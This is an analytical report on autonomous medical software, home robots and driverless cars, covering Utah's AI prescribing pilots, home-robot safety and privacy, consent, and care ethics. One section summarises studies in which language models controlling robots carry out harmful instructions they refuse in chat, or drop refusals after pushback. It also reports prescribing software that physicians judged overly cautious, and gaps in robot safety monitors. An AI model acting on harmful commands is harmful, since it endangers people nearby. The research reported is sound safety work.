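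Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program of this kind on X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent, while the hospitals' original reports had caught about 72 percent. At that sensitivity, the program could clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8 percent of the whole workload. It would also have cleared the ten abnormal X-rays it missed, so 1 in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal. This proportion was high because most of these patients were ill. It would be much lower in a group of mostly healthy people, so the operating conditions for such software should specify whose X-rays it may read.

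Autonomous surgery remains largely experimental. Some machines already cut without a hand guiding them, such as lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone for a new joint, but they follow a plan approved by a surgeon, who watches and can stop them. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a person controlling it, correcting its own errors. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The first trials on living patients will need a surgeon ready to take over, and the robot will not be fully autonomous until it can operate without one.

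### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, allows the company's software to authorise prescription renewals that by law only a licensed professional can approve. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional rules for 12 months, as long as the company keeps to the plan it proposed, but it did not change the law.

Doctronic's evidence before launch was thin. Its proposal, which the Utah Department of Commerce attached to the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Deseret News (2026) repeated the 99 percent figure when the state announced the program. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also covered urgent care, whereas deciding whether a woman should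 continue a blood pressure drug she has taken for six years depends on slow changes that a single conversation can miss.

**The first results.** Doctronic's own physicians produced the data for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Of the requests the software declined to renew, physicians agreed with 69 percent and called the other 31 percent overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, that gives roughly:

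| Software's recommendation | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Do not renew | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Do not renew | Physician thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The 97 percent figure overstates the software's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the score. If two physicians had reviewed every case separately, the second would probably have objected to some of the 66 as well. Both also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new painkiller, neither physician was likely to notice.

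A slide in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* gives a more favourable comparison, in which clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If this is correct, some of the disagreement with the software reflects ordinary differences between doctors. Only the patients' outcomes could show whether the doctors were right when they agreed.

Early safety reports were reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the cases of disagreement as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to mislead the software had found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. *Utah's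 Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

**The licensing board's objection.** On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the program's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

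State officials refused the next day. They said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

That reply is convincing about the first phase but does not address the board's main concern. The program exists to find out whether the physician can stop approving each renewal, and the physician's presence now is little evidence of how safe the program will be without one. The board's argument also has a weakness, because it describes how doctors should renew prescriptions, which is not how many renewals happen.

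**Missing clinical information.** The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) accepts that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. It points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last supplied, without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a higher standard than these practices meet.

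The office also concedes the main weakness of this comparison, which is that Doctronic serves patients with long-term illnesses, for whom medical history matters most. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers a short gap, while software that renews a prescription every 90 days could provide a patient's only check for a year. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it record the reasons of those who decline both. It rejected a strict requirement partly because 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no recent records to share.

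The office wanted stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the software should ask about unusual bruising, dark stools, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is worrying. The patient should also have current laboratory results on file and see a physician after about 90 days. The laboratory requirement seems to conflict with the office's statement in the same memorandum that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

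Utah has since removed two drugs from the list, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now enters the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This improves on the old rule, under which 250 patients who mostly wanted antihistamines could have allowed unreviewed renewals of blood thinners.

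Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve every renewal. No available evidence therefore suggests that any Doctronic prescription has reached a pharmacy unreviewed. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October, and the AI office had said it still had to decide on any extension, so the service may no longer be running.

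### Prescribing for new patients

Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. Adult patients photograph their faces from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software then scores the acne and chooses a treatment, which may be a first prescription. This task is harder than Doctronic's in one way, because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

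The treatments are low-risk. HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels and no pills, and that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, considers redness, dryness and peeling the most likely side effects. Severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and known contraindications are "hard stops", meaning the software must block the prescription or pass the case to a physician. Doctors usually avoid prescribing tretinoin, one of the permitted drugs, to pregnant women, but the software can miss a pregnancy because it relies on what the patient reports, and she may not yet know she is pregnant.

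Human review of Nolla's prescriptions falls in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly and afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10 percent, monthly |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95 percent agreement between the software and the reviewing physicians, miss no hard stops, and get the AI office's approval. If a serious injury or critical failure occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

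The medical board had more influence this time. Nolla met its members before the state gave approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objected. He said software practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and he doubted that it could.

Neither HealthDay, which covered the pilot on 4 November, nor Holland & Knight reports that Nolla has left the first stage. As with Doctronic, there is therefore no public evidence that Nolla has issued a prescription without review.

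### How much the stages can prove

Staged release is a sensible way to introduce medical software because a physician catches some of the early mistakes before they reach a patient, but the early stages are small. If software makes no serious errors in 250 renewals, the same reasoning that applied to fatal crashes gives an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on its serious error rate, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would make 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 renewals are too few to establish that.

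Testing hard stops is even more difficult. If only 20 of Nolla's first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the prescription, the software could catch all 20 and still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent. Companies could add many more tests by running invented patients through the software, including some who describe their symptoms vaguely or forget to mention a drug. Regulators should ask for tests on both real and invented patients, because companies can invent large numbers of patients but can't anticipate everything real ones will do.

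The required level of agreement also varies between pilots. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement in the first phase and more than 99 percent in the second. Nolla needs 95 percent. The Doctronic agreement lists how often the system matches physicians as a measure but sets no pass mark. Neither the 91 nor the 97 percent figure for Doctronic would meet Legion's first threshold. A stricter standard for psychiatric drugs makes sense because a mistake could leave a suicidal patient without help, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner can also kill someone.

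Agreement rates also give every mistake the same weight. A program that is wrong about harmless antihistamines in five of 100 prescriptions scores worse than one that is wrong about a single dangerous interaction. A better rule would set an error limit for each level of harm. Doctronic already grades its disagreements by risk, so the state could write such limits into its next agreement with the company.

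Decisions about these rules will soon affect many more patients. In October Utah also approved August AI, which renews existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three new pilots could eventually provide treatment plans and medicines without human review. In its slides for the medical board, the state mentions about 40 further proposals and suggests that software might one day earn something like a physician's licence after an FDA evaluation and a supervised "digital residency".

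### What patients must know and may refuse

Before Doctronic's software discusses a renewal, it must give the patient the company's name and contact details, disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, explain how the company will use and share the patient's data, and provide a way to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this information before continuing and consent to taking part.

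The required list omits several things that a careful patient would want to know: how often physicians disagreed with the software, whether a physician will check this particular renewal before it goes out, and that the software may not have seen the patient's medical records. A patient in the second phase could reasonably assume that the physician named on the prescription had read it. The sentence "No doctor will review this prescription before you receive it" would correct that assumption. Patients could not learn this from the label "AI" alone, since AI helps with a great deal of medicine that doctors still supervise.

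A competent adult may generally refuse medical treatment, including treatment by a machine. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue for a specific right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They cite patients' interest in the role their physician plays, the possibility of biased or opaque software, and concern about how such systems may affect society. A critic could reply that patients have no general right to choose their doctor's tools and cannot, for example, insist that a laboratory count blood cells by hand. This objection holds for tools that a clinician uses and answers for, but it is much weaker when the software replaces the clinician.

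The right to refuse AI care is worth little to a patient whose only alternative is to go without the drug. Utah's rules are good on this point. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason, and the state's AI office promises those in any active pilot a free video consultation with a physician at any hour. But physicians cost money, so companies will have a reason to make the request button hard to find or the wait long. The state should therefore publish how many patients ask for a physician and how long they wait.

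Emergencies need a different rule because the patient may be unable to consent. Bystanders may use a defibrillator on an unconscious man because almost anyone in his position would want it. That reasoning does not cover decisions on which people reasonably disagree, such as when to stop life support.

### Counting better access

The UN committee that monitors the right to health asks whether care is available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality. Utah's patients cannot enforce the underlying treaty because the United States has signed but never ratified it. The committee's criteria are still useful because under them access and quality are parts of the same right. A state therefore cannot justify dangerous software merely because it is easy to reach, or defend an excellent clinic that a third of patients never manage to visit.

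Suppose 1,000 people need to renew a drug. Clinics would renew it on time for 900 of them and give one a harmful renewal. Software would renew it on time for 980 and give three a harmful renewal. With software, 80 fewer people would have a gap in treatment, but two more would receive a harmful renewal. Neither number matters much for an antihistamine. With a blood thinner, a gap can lead to a stroke and a bad renewal to a serious bleed, so whether software is better depends on how long the gaps last and how severe the errors are. A single verdict on the list of roughly 190 drugs would hide these differences.

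The benefit also depends on the care each patient already has. A patient with a good family doctor gains a little convenience from Doctronic but may lose the yearly visit at which the doctor would have noticed rising blood sugar. The JHF article warns about this loss, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. A patient with no doctor gains the most from the software but may also face the most risk, since nobody else is monitoring the treatment.

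Claims about the total benefit remain speculative. The AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in obtaining prescriptions, but he includes cases where people can't afford the medicine, and faster renewals will not lower its price. Whether Nolla saves patients money is also uncertain. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed cream about $50 a month, or about $660 a year together, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300 before any medicine.

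The Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients get their drugs on time and keep taking them, and to publish the findings. About three months after launch, its AI office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. That order is a mistake, because the state would accept the greater risk of unreviewed prescriptions before knowing whether the service helps anyone. Doctronic could already record how many days each patient had been without pills when they applied and how soon they received more, and compare these figures with those for similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

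## Checking robots and automated care in the home

A home robot may do dozens of jobs around children, guests and paid carers who had no part in choosing it, whereas a prescription program does one job for a patient who chose to use it.

### What the machines do alone in late 2026

Robot vacuum cleaners map rooms, choose a route, steer around furniture and return to their dock without human approval. The usual harm is a stumble or a damaged cable. Fall detectors make more serious decisions. An Apple Watch calls the emergency services if it detects a hard fall and the wearer then lies still for about a minute. Few people object to this fully autonomous decision, because a missed fall is far more harmful than an unnecessary ambulance.

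Makers of humanoid robots promise something much broader. NEO, a 30-kilogram robot about as tall as an adult, is one of the first on sale to households. Its maker, 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, takes orders at $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans to deliver in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy". The Robot Report lists opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night among the robot's first functions. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO probably can't handle a task that takes longer than 30 seconds.

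For harder chores, the owner books a session in "Expert Mode". 1X says the expert remotely supervises the robot, but press accounts describe an employee in a virtual reality headset who moves its body. NEO is therefore not autonomous during these sessions. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an early press trial in which a person controlled every movement. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The trial tested the robot's body and the operator's skill, so it is not evidence about the software. 1X's specifications list hand speed and battery life but not the share of chores that NEO finishes without an expert, which is the figure a buyer most needs.

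Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that robots from Figure, a Californian rival, completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 percent. Figure ran the test and published the results itself, and it counted a task as a success only if the robot finished all of it. The success rate therefore does not separate harmless failures, such as leaving a towel unfolded, from dangerous ones, such as knocking somebody over.

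### Physical safety

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, requires a maker to list the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce it, first by changing the design, then by adding protective devices, and last by putting warnings in the manual. The 2014 edition covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions as well as from motors and batteries. It does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. A maker could bring such a robot within the standard's scope by capping its speed in software, since a home robot does not need to run indoors.

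NEO's soft body and covered joints are safety measures built into its design. 1X also claims a head injury criterion below 250. Crash engineers calculate this number from how sharply and for how long a blow accelerates the head, and American car tests allow up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. In its specification, 1X does not say which impact the 250 describes, such as a blow from a moving arm or the 30-kilogram robot falling on a frail woman.

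The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Haklidir, 2026, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*), so it will probably cover NEO by the time 1X sells it in Europe. Makers must assess the risks of a machine that shares space with people. A self-learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If a self-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm, an independent body must assess that system.

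It is much harder to define the task of a robot sold on its ability to do almost anything owners ask than that of a vacuum cleaner. A maker could make the rule meaningless by defining the task as "housework", so assessors should insist on a list of permitted rooms, objects, weights and kinds of contact with people. Such limits work even when the robot fails to recognise a danger. 1X has already set one by blocking cooking at first, according to SMARTmania.

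Makers can also add a second program that watches the robot and stops it before it causes harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could do this. It used 438 videos of dangerous robot behaviour at home, some made with a video generator and some recorded in a simulator. Annotators marked when the robot visibly headed towards the danger and when the accident could no longer be avoided. A warning earned full marks only if it came after the first moment and at least 200 milliseconds before the second. The models often overlooked the relevant object, got the timing wrong and failed to work out the physical consequences.

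Pu and colleagues also built a monitor in which a small model watches continuously and passes doubtful scenes to a larger, slower one. It checks one frame a second while the scene looks safe and five a second when it does not. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 metres per second, so an arm could finish a full swing between two checks. Such a monitor might catch a robot putting metal in a microwave, but only force limits in the joints can protect someone from a sudden blow. All 438 test videos contain a hazard, so the test cannot show how often the monitor would stop a robot that was acting safely. The videos cover six areas of the home, but not the kitchen.

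### Cameras, operators and guests

NEO has two wide-angle cameras in its head and four microphones, and during a session the operator sees and hears through them. The owner schedules the session and then admits the operator by voice or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must never enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it.

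BGR reports that defenders of these robots compare the operator to a cleaner or a plumber, whom people also let into their homes. The comparison fits what the operator sees during the session, but a plumber does not take away a video of the home. 1X also uses the sessions to train its software. Its founder and chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes this as a kind of social contract with the first buyers, although 1X promises that NEO works for owners who refuse to share data.

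Footage from home robots can spread further than even volunteers expect. In 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media through workers who labelled images. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the test homes had agreed to be recorded.

Guests, such as a nurse, a grandchild's friend or a neighbour who has come to talk about her divorce, have not agreed to be watched or recorded. A coloured light is no use to guests who are blind or don't know what the colour means. European data protection law exempts what people do purely within their own household, so a guest may have little claim against the host, but the exemption does not cover a company that receives the recordings. At a minimum, the robot should announce aloud that a remote person has connected,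 and guests should be able to switch off its cameras and microphones without the owner's password.

Someone who lives with the owner is in a weaker position than a guest, who can leave. 1X lets owners monitor NEO through an app and steer it from anywhere in the world. A daughter could use this to check on her father, but a controlling husband could also use it to watch his wife. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier warnings that abusers could use robots to spy on or frighten a partner, or could destroy a robot the partner is fond of. The warning light and the announcement should therefore also work when the owner is steering.

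### Who can consent

The buyer of a care robot can consent only for himself. If a son buys a lifting robot for his mother, he can accept the price and the company's terms, but only she can agree to let it hold her. She may welcome its help getting out of bed but refuse it in the shower. Dementia does not remove this right all at once. A woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still know clearly who and what she will allow to touch her. If she cannot understand a particular decision, someone with legal authority has to make it according to what she would want. She must also be able to change her mind during a lift. Because an immediate halt would leave her suspended, the robot should respond to "stop" by lowering her gently.

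Consent weakens when one machine passes instructions to another, a problem Haklidir calls consent chain degradation. For example, a resident tells her home hub to keep the house tidy. The hub assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot and tells it to arrange with a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each instruction is a reasonable interpretation of the one before, but the resident never agreed to throw anything away.

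Haklidir proposes that robots calculate a score before each action. With the weights from a healthcare example, it is:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × vagueness

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the robot must ask again if their total exceeds 0.45. In the example, a patient has agreed to "daily care". Three hours later, a bedside robot at the end of a three-robot chain is about to give her a pill. The pill scores 0.6 for irreversibility, and the consent scores 0.3 for vagueness. The delay is three hours out of a permitted eight (0.375), and the chain is three robots out of a permitted five (0.6). The total is 0.495, so the robot asks again. Moving her pillow would score 0.215, so the robot would go ahead without asking.

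If the pill had arrived at once, the weighted sum would have been 0.42, which would not by itself have made the robot ask, even though a swallowed pill is just as hard to take back. Haklidir adds two simpler rules that cover most of this problem. The system checks whether the original permission included that type of action, and it must get fresh consent for anything it classes as irreversible, such as throwing things out, regardless of the score. These rules are also easier to explain to a resident than a weighted sum whose weights still need testing. In Haklidir's analysis, none of the four main EU laws on data, AI, machinery and product liability covers consent that passes between machines.

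### What robots do with harmful instructions

Even careful consent rules don't protect people if the robot obeys orders to do harm. NEO uses a large language model to converse. Researchers have tested several such models as decision-makers for robots, though none of the tests below involved NEO.

Azeem and colleagues first tested two models, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B, for discrimination. They gave the models unfinished sentences about decisions a robot might have to make, such as how far to trust a person in shared work. They then varied the description of the person and calculated the probability of each answer. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, paralysed, mute or "gypsy". It chose pity as the robot's facial expression on meeting a blind person. When it had to pick someone to help cook dinner, it almost always picked a person without a disability over a disabled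 person, whatever the disability. Mistral chose disgust as the expression for Jewish and Muslim people. Both models also tended to give able-bodied people a low priority for rescue, so not every result disfavoured disadvantaged groups.

The researchers deliberately put these descriptions into the prompts to see what would happen if a designer allowed it. A robot whose software never passes such labels to its language model would avoid the most direct route to discrimination. But a home robot hears a lot of conversation, and it would be hard to keep every mention of someone's religion or illness from the model.

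In a second experiment, four chatbots available in December 2023 judged whether each task on a list, 31 of them harmful, was acceptable for a robot to carry out. HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, so those two seem to have recognised the offence more readily by its name than from a description of the act. Each chatbot judged the list only once, in text, and the models are now old.

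The problem persists in newer models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models harmful requests first as text and then as instructions for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18 to 25 percent, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. On the physical robot, six models that chose its hand positions refused 18 percent of 612 trials, and three models that set the angle of each joint refused 41 percent of 252. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. Some models missed the hazard, some named it but did not work out the consequences, and some recognised it and acted anyway.

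The way engineers connect a model to a robot may explain part of this. Usually, the software repeatedly prompts the model for the next movement but never prompts it to judge whether the task is a good idea. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, used this setup to let GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm, with instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. In 15 trials, the model attempted the harm every time and completed it four times. Grover then asked the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. Its answers would have stopped all 15 dangerous trials and none of 15 harmless ones.

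That fix is promising and easy to add, but the evidence for it is limited. The 15 trials used only three different tasks, and even if the trials were independent, a check with a perfect record over them could still miss up to 18 percent of dangerous instructions. A check before the first movement also cannot catch a danger that appears later, such as a toddler walking up to the basket.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of 11,480 episodes, found more mixed results. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, followed dangerous instructions far more often when controlling a robot than when answering questions about one. Three closed models did not show this difference, but each either gave in after a single reassurance or refused harmless tasks too often. These results may differ from those of the other two studies because the teams tested different models or connected them to the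 robot differently. Models also dropped their refusals after pushback about twice as often in the simulator as in chat, which matters in a home where a child can tell the robot "Mum said it's OK".

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey of robot models that turn images and words into movement, describes a similar weakness in an earlier test, in which agents did not reliably reject an order to put bread on a stove and turn it on. Clumsiness provides some protection for now, since Grover's arm failed to finish eleven of the fifteen harmful tasks. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent suggests this protection will not last. Buyers and regulators should therefore ask for measurements of how often the model refuses harmful orders while controlling the robot, and how often it refuses ordinary chores.

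### Does a care robot isolate people or free them?

Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that robots cannot give older people what they need most from care, which is the company and concern of other people. A companion robot may cheer someone up, but in the Sparrows' view it does so by encouraging her to believe, falsely, that it cares about her. They also expected care providers under financial pressure to replace staff with machines. Even a robot that only mops the floor could then make someone lonelier, if it replaced the only person who stopped to talk to her.

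In *Granny and the Robots*, Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012) shared the worries about isolation and deception and added a worry about loss of control. A machine that lifts and moves an older woman on someone else's schedule may make her feel like an object. A robot that begins by turning off a forgotten stove could end up restraining her whenever its software predicts a risk. The Sharkeys still thought that careful use of care robots could leave some people better off.

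Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson (2010), in *Robot Caregivers*, argued that robots could expand the freedom of both carers and the people they look after. They drew on the capability approach, which judges an arrangement by what it enables people to do and be. For example, a man who needs help after using the toilet and gets a different agency worker every week may find a machine he controls far less humiliating than another stranger. It would also let him save his time with people for conversation. This advantage disappears if a remote operator has to guide the machine through a camera.

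The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe takes a position between these positions. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that care is a relationship rather than a set of tasks, so a robot that performs a task perfectly can still damage the care around it. She would judge the robot partly by how it affects the relationships and responsibilities of the people involved.

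Londoño and colleagues surveyed 298 carers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking. Carers generally approved, especially of robots for fetching and heavy physical work, but were less keen on robots for tasks that involve a lot of personal contact. They expected less work, lower risk and more autonomy for patients, but worried about reliability, human oversight and their jobs. However, they were judging descriptions of the robots, and a carer with a bad back has reasons to welcome a lifting robot that a patient may not share.

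Evidence from real use is mixed. Market Business News reports that a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also problems with usability and safety. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright, who found that robots meant to lighten the work in elder care increased it and left workers less skilled. If charging, moving and supervising a robot takes up the time it was meant to save staff, residents don't get the promised benefit or more company.

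In a 2017 report to the Human Rights Council, Rosa Kornfeld-Matte, then the UN's independent expert on older people's rights, accepted that robots could support older people's autonomy but warned of threats to their privacy, dignity and contact with other people. She recommended building human rights into the design from the start and involving older people in it. The report does not bind states. It treats older people as having a say over the machine, not just as patients to be kept safe.

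Much of this dispute depends on whether the robot adds to human help or replaces it, which an authority can measure. Before supplying a woman with a robot, the authority should record how many hours a week she spends with other people, and check again after three and six months. If the hours have fallen against her wishes, the authority should restore the visits, even if the robot has worked perfectly. She should also be able to return the robot without losing her place in the queue for a human carer.

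### A resident with dementia at the front door

At 2 a.m. in January, an 83-year-old woman with moderate dementia puts on her coat and walks to her front door. A home robot detects her. Her daughter, who lives twenty minutes away, has told the robot to keep her mother safe.

If the robot locks the door, the woman will not freeze or walk into traffic, but she may panic or climb out of a window, and the lock could kill her in a fire. Locking her in also takes away her liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention allows detention only on listed grounds and under a legal procedure, and under the UN disability convention a disability can never justify it. It is less clear when these rules apply to a purely private family arrangement, but a public authority that supplied the robot could hardly ignore them. A daughter who sets a lock through an app has followed no legal procedure. The robot could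 also confine her mother without a lock, by moving her walking frame out of reach every evening, which is very close to the one harmful instruction that all four chatbots accepted.

If the robot does nothing, she stays free, and on many nights that would be the right choice. She may only want to look at the snow or let the cat in, and nobody would expect an 83-year-old without dementia to ask permission for that. But if she gets lost and sits down in the cold, she may die because of a decision she did not understand. The manufacturer could not then treat the robot's inaction as neutral, because it sold the robot to the family to watch over her.

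Alerting someone leaves the door unlocked and brings in a person who knows her, but it works only if that person answers and arrives in time. Walking at 3 km/h, she could be a kilometre away before her daughter reached the house. False alarms are also a problem. If she goes to the door twenty times a month and leaves once, a robot that calls every time will wake her daughter nineteen times for nothing, and the daughter will eventually mute her phone.

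Before alerting anyone, the robot should therefore try milder steps, such as turning on the lights, telling the woman what time it is and asking where she is going. It should not say that her dead husband will be home soon, even if that would keep her indoors, because that is the kind of deception the Sparrows feared. If she opens the door, the robot should call her daughter and tell the woman it is doing so. If nobody answers within a minute or two, it should try a neighbour or a night care service, and then the emergency services. Engineers should program these steps as fixed rules, since a language model might skip them after one reassuring sentence from a confused woman.

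The best time to agree on such a plan is early in the illness, when she can say what she would want and who may watch through the cameras. A lock is defensible only if she has repeatedly come close to serious harm, company and alerts have failed, and someone with legal authority has approved it and reviews it regularly. It must also open automatically in a fire. Even then, keeping the door shut for two minutes while a night carer reaches her is much easier to justify than locking it until morning.

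## Deciding whether fewer deaths justify removing the human

People who favour autonomous systems often answer worries about locked doors, cameras and missed diagnoses by pointing to the deaths that human error already causes. Their argument has four steps:

1. In certain operating conditions, a machine would cause fewer deaths than the people who do the job now.
2. Every year of delay therefore costs the lives that the machine would have saved.
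3. A state should not let people die if it can prevent their deaths at a reasonable cost.
4. So the state should allow the machine and, once it is affordable and widely available, perhaps require it.

Writers on driverless cars often support step 1 by saying that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. That figure does not show that a machine would do better, because a car that never drinks or texts can still make mistakes that few people would. Crash rates like Waymo's are much better evidence, but a lower rate per mile guarantees fewer deaths only if people don't travel much more. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, cite an estimate that driverless cars could increase the distance travelled by up to 14 percent by carrying people without licences, older people and disabled people. If such cars did all the driving, caused 10 percent fewer deaths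 per mile and increased travel by the full 14 percent, total deaths would rise by 2.6 percent (0.9 × 1.14 = 1.026). The benefits of the new trips might well justify that rise, but the cars could not then be defended on the ground that they save lives.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. They also think human driving should be illegal once driverless cars put third parties at less risk than human drivers do, because human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others without their consent. In their view, the public resents any danger from cars that it thinks is unnecessary for getting around, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. A safer car that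 could make the same trip would make much of the remaining danger unnecessary too.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey state the principle behind this comparison. If two equally available means serve your purpose equally well, you must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk, even if the safer one is modestly more burdensome for you. This explains why driving home drunk is wrong even when waiting for a taxi is a nuisance. They count losing the pleasure of driving as a modest burden, since enthusiasts can still drive on a racetrack.

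Bhargava and Berkey also say that even 5 or 10 percent more risk to others is significant. By that standard, it seems wrong for even a sober, careful person to drive on an errand at dusk when it could easily wait until morning. They accept something close to this, since they think driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. Someone who finds that too strict could set a much higher threshold, and a gap in risk as large as the one Waymo reports would still exceed it.

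The comparison with drunk driving fits some drivers better than others. A careful driver may already be safer than a machine that outperforms the average driver, in which case Bhargava and Berkey's principle implies that she should keep driving. Sparrow and Howard recognise that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most deaths, but they expect machines to become safer than even the best drivers soon after becoming safer than the average one.

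### What waiting costs

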